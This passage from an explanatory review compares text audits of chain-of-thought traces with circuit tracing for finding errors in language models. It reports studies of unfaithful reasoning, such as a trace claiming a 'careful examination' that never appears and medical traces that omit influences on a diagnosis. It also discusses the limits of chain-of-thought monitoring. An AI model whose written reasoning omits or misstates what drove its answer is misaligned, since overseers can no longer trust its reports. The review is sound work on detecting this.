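The same researchers looked for faulty proofs behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2, it tried one example, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the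 same model judged the step invalid.

These shortcuts are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers generated new answers to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. A text auditor can catch this type of unfaithfulness because the gap in the proof is visible, but can't tell from the trace how the model arrived at n = 1. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

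### Do hard problems force the reasoning into the text?

The main reply to this evidence is that traces are more informative when a model can't solve the problem without them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this argument on how transformers work. Information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

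The comparison questions above need only a few facts, so models may not need a trace to answer them. The low rates of contradiction also fit the view that most traces are informative. However, the architecture guarantees only that some of the necessary information passes through the text. People can usually read this text because models learn from human language, but Korbak and colleagues warn that other relevant reasoning may stay hidden. They also warn that further training could make traces less readable, and that models with new architectures might not need to write down their reasoning.

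Later experiments support part of the argument. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that traces had little influence on answers to easy tasks but constrained them tightly on hard ones, where errors in the trace carried through to the answer. A false step that an auditor finds in an easy problem may therefore not have affected the answer.

The paper measures difficulty by the model's accuracy, so a task can be hard for one model and easy for another. On the same tasks, errors carried through more often for Llama than for Gemma. If this pattern holds, a trace that is necessary for today's model may have little effect on a stronger model's answer.

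Even when a model needs its reasoning trace to reach an answer, the trace can leave out an important influence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult medical diagnoses. Among correct responses that depended on the trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Sex can be relevant to a diagnosis, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. But if it led a model to a wrong diagnosis, an auditor would be unlikely to find the cause in the text.

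These results don't contradict the argument from architecture. A trace can contain intermediate results that the model needs without listing everything that affected them.

Readability is easier to measure than faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate traces for legibility and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These ratings could reveal a decline in legibility or coverage over time, but a rater given only the trace can't detect an influence the trace omits. According to the paper, traces also may not stay monitorable.

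### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuit tracing doesn't depend on what the model writes, but several circuits may explain the same output. For example, the logical function XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether only A is true or only B is true. The two methods always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ.

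Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tested every possible sub-network by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each of these as logic gates. This gives roughly 45,500 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with each other.

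The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these figures suggest. A language model has too many possible circuits to check this by enumerating them.

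Attribution graphs avoid one source of this ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues searched for any sub-network that gave the right output. Circuit tracing instead calculates each edge with a formula, so the same model, prompt and transcoder always give the same full graph. But the explanation can still change depending on which transcoder is used, how the graph is pruned and how its features are grouped.

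In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in real language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with tokens of one frequency also worked for the others. The differences therefore may not mean that the models copied rare and common tokens in different ways. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

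The researchers also ran a control on small networks known to have learned two separate mechanisms. Their tests detected the difference, so they can distinguish mechanisms that are separate. The circuits in this study consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the result may not apply to the finer features in attribution graphs. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a method such as CRV appears to find a different structure for each kind of error.

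Some of the variation comes from the data used to find a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from the same model could have little overlap when researchers resampled the data. More data or better estimates might reduce this instability, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid.

Other circuits are more stable, so stability has to be tested for each one. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced how language models grade text. Circuits found with paraphrased instructions overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. A second attribution method found the same main part of the circuit.

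### Clear descriptions of features in random networks

Even if a graph has the right connections, the labels on its features may be misleading. Researchers often use a language model to describe what activates a feature, then test whether that description predicts which tokens activate it. Accurate predictions make the label plausible, but they don't show that the network learned the concept or uses it.

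*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to language models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on these models and on normal ones, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave each token in the trained models a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. So the test detects structure, but some of that structure comes from the input text rather than from anything the model has learned.

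Features in trained models can still be meaningful. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than features in the random networks, which mostly responded to one token or a few. This suggests that the later-layer features represent more abstract concepts, a difference the usual score doesn't capture. The experiment raises doubt about the labels in attribution graphs but doesn't test them directly, because it used autoencoders rather than transcoders.

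This doubt matters for attempts to automate circuit tracing. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features by their descriptions. These groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability, but given the results for random networks, that isn't strong evidence of faithfulness. A better test used questions about capitals that require an intermediate fact, such as the state a city is in. The method found a group for this fact in 97 of 100 prompts.

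### A transcoder that skips a step

Attribution graphs appear to have no standard benchmark for faithfulness. One difficulty is that researchers rarely know a language model's true computation, so they have nothing to compare a graph with. If they build a small network by hand, they know its computation and can check the graph against it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, does this with a network that takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer computes

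e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a and c are +1 while b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal, g and h are both 0, so i is 0.

The network therefore needs two steps, but a cross-layer transcoder trained on it learned only one. Features in the first layer wrote directly to the outputs of both layers, and no feature in the second layer was ever active. The transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly for all 16 inputs, but the resulting circuit left out the influence of e, f, g and h on i.

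According to the post, the cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Activating a new feature in the second layer increases this penalty more than having an active feature from the first layer write to one more place. Merging layers is helpful when they repeat the same work, as in the seven Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues combined, but misleading when one layer transforms the result of another.

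The evidence from language models is indirect. In graphs of Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the influence was spread much more evenly. The transcoders came from different sources, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. A matched comparison on GPT-2, a small older model, showed a similar shift. Only with the cross-layer transcoder did the first layer often have more than three times as many active features as later ones.

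Lindsey and colleagues' account of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku also relies on a cross-layer transcoder. The account could be right even if the graph skips a step, since recognising a name could still suppress a refusal. But the skipped step might be the one where recognition goes wrong, which is the step an auditor most needs to find.

### What interventions can settle

Interventions answer part of this objection because they change the original model rather than the transcoder. In the handmade network, cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation, even though the transcoder's circuit lacks that connection. In Haiku, suppressing the recognition features eventually removed the hallucination about Karpathy, which is strong evidence that those features influenced it.

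An intervention needs a comparison, because any large change to a model may alter its output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) compared changes to traced features with changes to randomly chosen ones and found that changing the traced features had a substantially larger effect. ELIA also uses a language model to explain graphs in plain words. Its explanations of circuits passed every check against the underlying analysis, but those checks did not test whether the graphs describe the model correctly.

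Testing a circuit on its own also requires removing every connection outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this strict test with a looser one that keeps every outgoing connection of the parts the circuit uses. The looser test made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

Even strict interventions may not narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as one of the algorithms predicts. They found 159 perfect matches in the same small network, including some for each algorithm.

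Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the earlier leap-year example, either strengthening the "leap year" feature or suppressing "say 28" could make the model write 29. Either explanation would be good enough for someone who only wants to correct the output. Someone who wants to know where the error came from needs more, because the two repairs point to different faults and both can work.

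Text and circuits can also serve as checks on each other. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether methods that look inside the model also identify the tokens that seem important to a reader of the trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes a related check that uses a circuit graph for each sentence of the trace. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show which of the two accounts was wrong.

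### Do people find more errors?

An attribution can be faithful and still not help anyone find a mistake. There is some demand for such help. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight reported reviewing reasoning traces sometimes or often. That sample is too small and specialised to represent users in general.

The evidence on whether people read traces critically is discouraging. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people a model's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with text and images. The researchers altered some of the reasoning by omitting something, adding a contradiction or inserting a hallucination, and varied how confident it sounded. People who agreed with the model tended to trust it, but neither agreement nor trust reliably indicated whether they had noticed the error.

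Models doing the same task caught most contradictions and hallucinations but were much less reliable at spotting omissions. Omissions are the problem Bürger and colleagues found in medical traces, so a second model reading the text may perform worst where the text is least faithful.

These studies can't show whether text or circuits are more useful. The graphs in the study of mathematics students displayed the written reasoning, not the model's internal features, and *Critical or Compliant?* tested only text. A direct comparison would need errors with known causes, such as a hint that reliably changes the answer. Participants would receive the written reasoning, the attribution graph or both, and all would have the same time limit. The score should count how often they find the true cause, not just a false step.

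## What is gained by access to the model's internals, and what does it cost?

Access to a model's internals can show which computation produced an error, which can't be determined from the text alone. Circuit tracing requires a trained transcoder for each model and, at present, hours of human work for each graph. Nobody appears to have tested whether it explains errors better or worse than a text audit, so the claim by Lu and colleagues that their audit is more interpretable is based only on the access each approach needs.

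### A comparison without an experiment

Lu and colleagues compare their audit with circuit tracing in a single sentence of their abstract. They argue that the audit, unlike circuit tracing, doesn't need the model's parameters, and that it attributes errors in long traces more interpretably, generalises better and is more useful in practice.

The point about parameters is true by definition, but Lu and colleagues don't test the others in their paper. Outside the abstract, they mention circuit tracing only in their review of earlier work, where they credit attribution graphs with linking hallucinations to misactivated components. None of the seven detectors in their Appendix E uses an attribution graph.

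In a small claim-level experiment in the appendix, Lu and colleagues took one trace from each of their four groups and looked for claims that SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and CCP all scored alike. All three detectors were wrong on many of these claims. Lu and colleagues suggest that a good score on a whole trace may come from claim-level errors that cancel out. That would be a reason to audit claims separately, but four traces are too few to establish it. The text and captions also contradict each other. The text describes the Type I example as a false alarm and the next two as missed hallucinations, while the captions describe the reverse.

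The closest thing to a direct comparison is the evaluation of CRV by Zhao and colleagues, who claim insights "unattainable by other methods". They compared CRV with baselines that used output probabilities and activations, but not with an audit of the written reasoning. For the school mathematics problems, a language model read the steps and supplied the labels. Because the experiment treats those labels as correct, it can't show whether the graphs contain anything that the language model missed when reading the text.

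The evidence that the audit generalises is also thin. It covers one model, DeepSeek-R1, and one domain where facts are unusually easy to check. When GPT-4o-mini marked false claims, its prompt included reference passages and an evaluation of the final answer. The o3 model was given similar material to find the first false claim, and Lu and colleagues kept only the traces for which it picked the same sentence in all five runs. The audit treats DeepSeek-R1 as a black box, but the auditing models were given something close to an answer key. The audit might do much worse on a legal question with no agreed answer.

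The claim about interpretability is plausible in the everyday sense of the word, because a statement like "RFC 3866 changes the Message-ID field" is already in words, while someone has to name a feature. But Lu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to use either method, and a readable account can still leave out the real cause.

### Which claim, or which computation?

A text audit aims to trace an error back to the claim that led to it, which in the RFC 3866 case was probably the false title. Circuit tracing looks further back, for the computation that produced the title, such as a familiar name suppressing a refusal.

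A developer who wants to stop the model from inventing titles needs to know about the computation behind them, because the same fault could produce a different false title for the next document. But a graph can't show that a title is false, so someone still has to look up the RFC.

An audit also fails when the cause of an answer never appears in the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered a programming problem with a lookup table while its trace discussed only generic edge cases. A reader could still notice the table in the finished program, but not from the reasoning.

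### What providers release

Most users of leading commercial models can't carry out Lu and colleagues' audit either, because they never see the full trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model. By default, Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text, only an encrypted copy for use in later turns. The user pays for the hidden tokens either way. Some models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

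Anthropic used to disclose more of its models' reasoning. According to *extended thinking*, an older Anthropic guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same for Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read their raw reasoning, but OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this "for the time being", according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Pandey and colleagues only summaries of its reasoning.

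Pandey and colleagues found that token probabilities are just as scarce. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed them as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud service, though that may have changed.

Full reasoning traces are easier to get from open-weight models. Lu and colleagues got R1's traces from DeepSeek's service, and the hosting company Cerebras returns reasoning text for models such as Kimi. This weakens the practical case for text-only auditing, because the models with readable traces are mostly the ones whose weights are also public. Text-only auditing still has an advantage for users who lack the hardware to run a large model or the transcoders to trace its circuits.

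Providers could let outsiders audit hidden traces without publishing them. *TRUST* (2025) proposes dividing each trace among computer programs, language models and people, so that no auditor can reconstruct the whole. The division protects the provider's secrets but may hide errors that span several segments. For example, an auditor who saw only "19 days need 19 tablets" would have no reason to suspect that another segment gave February the wrong length.

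### Checking a 100-step trace

The text-based methods aren't always the cheap ones. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 29 tokens per sentence, so a trace of 100 steps would have about 2,900 tokens. The table gives rough estimates for a trace of that length:

| Method | Least access needed | Work for one trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, each with a stated confidence | Final answers | 5,800 tokens | Risk that the answer is wrong |
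| Semantic entropy of ten answers | Final answers | 29,000 tokens | Risk that the answer is wrong |
| Audit by Lu and colleagues | Full trace and reference documents | 16 calls to a small model, 46,000 tokens, and human checks | Graph of true and false claims |
| Resampling at every step | Full trace, and a model that will continue it | 14.5 million tokens | Effect of each step on the answer |
| Step probe | Open weights and labelled steps | One pass over 2,900 tokens | Risk score for each step |
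| CRV | Transcoders and labelled steps | 100 attribution graphs | Risk score for each step |
| Reading one graph per step | Transcoders | 300 hours of human work | Partial account of the computation |

The audit estimate assumes that 13 of the 100 claims are false, as in Type I traces, with one call for each false claim plus three for the trace as a whole. Resampling requires 100 continuations from each of 100 points, and each continuation replaces half the trace on average. The last row assumes three hours per graph.

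**A user who sees only a summary** can't reliably locate an error, because the model that wrote the summary may have left the error out or introduced it. The user can still estimate whether the answer is wrong by repeated sampling, which needs only the final answers. Del and colleagues got a useful signal from just two responses.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, each response also includes a count of the reasoning tokens, even when the text is hidden. Wrong traces tend to be longer, so this count is a rough warning sign. A user would have to keep the model's effort setting fixed, though, because that setting also changes the length.

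Another option is to ask for a new, checkable justification in place of the hidden trace. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) has a model list its claims, the passages that support each one, and optionally its confidence. A separate verifier model then estimates the probability that the passages support the claim, once with the passages visible and once with them hidden. The method flags a claim if

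KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) < KL(o ‖ p₀),

where o is the claimed confidence, p₁ and p₀ are the verifier's probabilities with and without the passages, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corresponding yes-or-no distributions.

Suppose a model cites the tablet question as evidence that February has 28 days, with 95% confidence. If the verifier assigns the claim a probability of 50% with the question hidden and 60% with it visible, the evidence supplies 0.03 bits. The method flags the claim because 95% confidence requires 0.71 bits. Evidence against a claim can pass this test, because a fall from 50% to 5% supplies the same 0.71 bits as a rise to 95%. The method therefore also needs the verifier's separate label for contradicted claims.

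This check takes two verifier judgements per claim. It can show that a justification is poorly supported, but the justification is new text that may not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

A user with the full trace and token probabilities can also look for the wrong step. They can have a strong critic read the trace in one call and use a search engine to check its factual claims. CCP needs no new responses if the host returns the probabilities of alternative tokens. Semantic entropy for each claim is much slower to compute. At the slowest speed Lu and colleagues reported, 2,900 tokens would take nearly six hours on a server with two A100 processors.

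Resampling would also show each step's effect on the answer, but only if the host lets the user submit part of a trace for the model to continue.

A user with open weights can run a probe with very little compute per trace. Labelling the steps takes the most effort, and false alarms remain a problem. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the 2026 streaming study, about 1.1% per step, a probe would flag about 67% of sound 100-step traces if false alarms were independent.

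A developer with trained transcoders can trace the computation behind any step. Training the transcoders may take thousands of processor-hours, but it only has to be done once per model. Reading the resulting graphs takes a person's time for every new trace. CRV can rank the steps automatically, but it raises so many false alarms that it would save that person little time.

### Moving to another model or task

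A text-based detector is easier to apply to a new model. In their meta-study *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov note that black-box methods work on closed models, although they may require calling a judge model, searching for evidence or generating repeated responses. White-box methods often depend on a particular model architecture, layer or version.

Some methods can get around this limit by using a proxy model. In Belikova and Rykov's classification, probes on hidden states or attention can use a separate open model, as REDE's variant for closed models does. Methods based on token probabilities generally can't, because they need the original model's uncertainty. This classification is a judgement about how the methods work rather than an experimental result. Belikova and Rykov also warn that a proxy supplies a different signal, so researchers shouldn't treat its results as equivalent to those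 from direct access.

A method that is easy to use may still be inaccurate on a new task. Lu and colleagues' audit needs a source of facts for each new subject, and a detector trained on labelled errors needs new labels. According to Belikova and Rykov, more supervision often improves a detector's accuracy on similar data but makes it harder to transfer to other tasks. CRV fits this pattern, since its classifiers mostly failed on tasks they hadn't trained on.

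One might hope to compare text and circuit methods through their published scores. Belikova and Rykov show why that doesn't work. They define a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together:

S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ).

The detector d receives an input x, an output y and the evidence E. Π converts the detector's result into the benchmark's format, for example by applying a threshold or adding up scores for separate claims. The metric μ compares the converted result with the label ℓ. Changing any part other than the detector can also change the score.

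They demonstrate this with 154 model outputs in which several people had marked the hallucinated text. They treated one person's marks as a detector's predictions and the other people's as the correct answer:

| Metric | Text that most of the others marked | Text that any of the others marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the marked passages | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Overlap in characters (F1) | 0.653 | 0.568 |
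| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Span Coverage F1 is their own metric, which counts a prediction as correct if it lies wholly inside a marked passage. It rises with the broader reference while the other two metrics fall, although the predictions are identical. It also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. A detector that marked one character in each passage would score a perfect 1.000 while covering only 3.1% of the hallucinated text.

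CRV scored 92.5% on arithmetic, and the critic o1-mini scored 87.9% on *ProcessBench*. These scores come from different metrics, problems and models, so they don't show that circuit tracing detects reasoning errors better than auditing the text.

### Screening before tracing

A staged procedure would use methods that need little compute to choose which steps to trace. A developer could sample each answer twice, send the doubtful traces to a critic or probe, and resample around the steps it flags. Testing three steps, with 100 continuations before and after each, would take about 870,000 tokens instead of 14.5 million. The developer would then read graphs only for the steps that changed the answer.

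Screening would also help people who audit the text. Users interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* found long traces repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. One wanted a tool to review each step and flag possible errors.

Nobody appears to have tested the full sequence. *TRUST* divides an audit between machines and people, but every auditor works from text. Zhao and colleagues went from a flagged step to a repair in two cases, but their screening required a graph for every step.

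Each stage would also lose some errors. If a probe caught 54% of wrong steps and a quarter of the graphs for those steps provided a satisfying explanation, only about 14% of wrong steps would be explained. This assumes that the two rates are independent and that one graph is enough for each wrong step.

Screening by disagreement would also discard some of the most useful cases. The first stage would not flag a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, so that mistake would never reach circuit tracing, even though text methods give the least information about its cause. A developer would therefore also need to send some unflagged traces to the later stages, chosen at random or because an outside source contradicts the answer.
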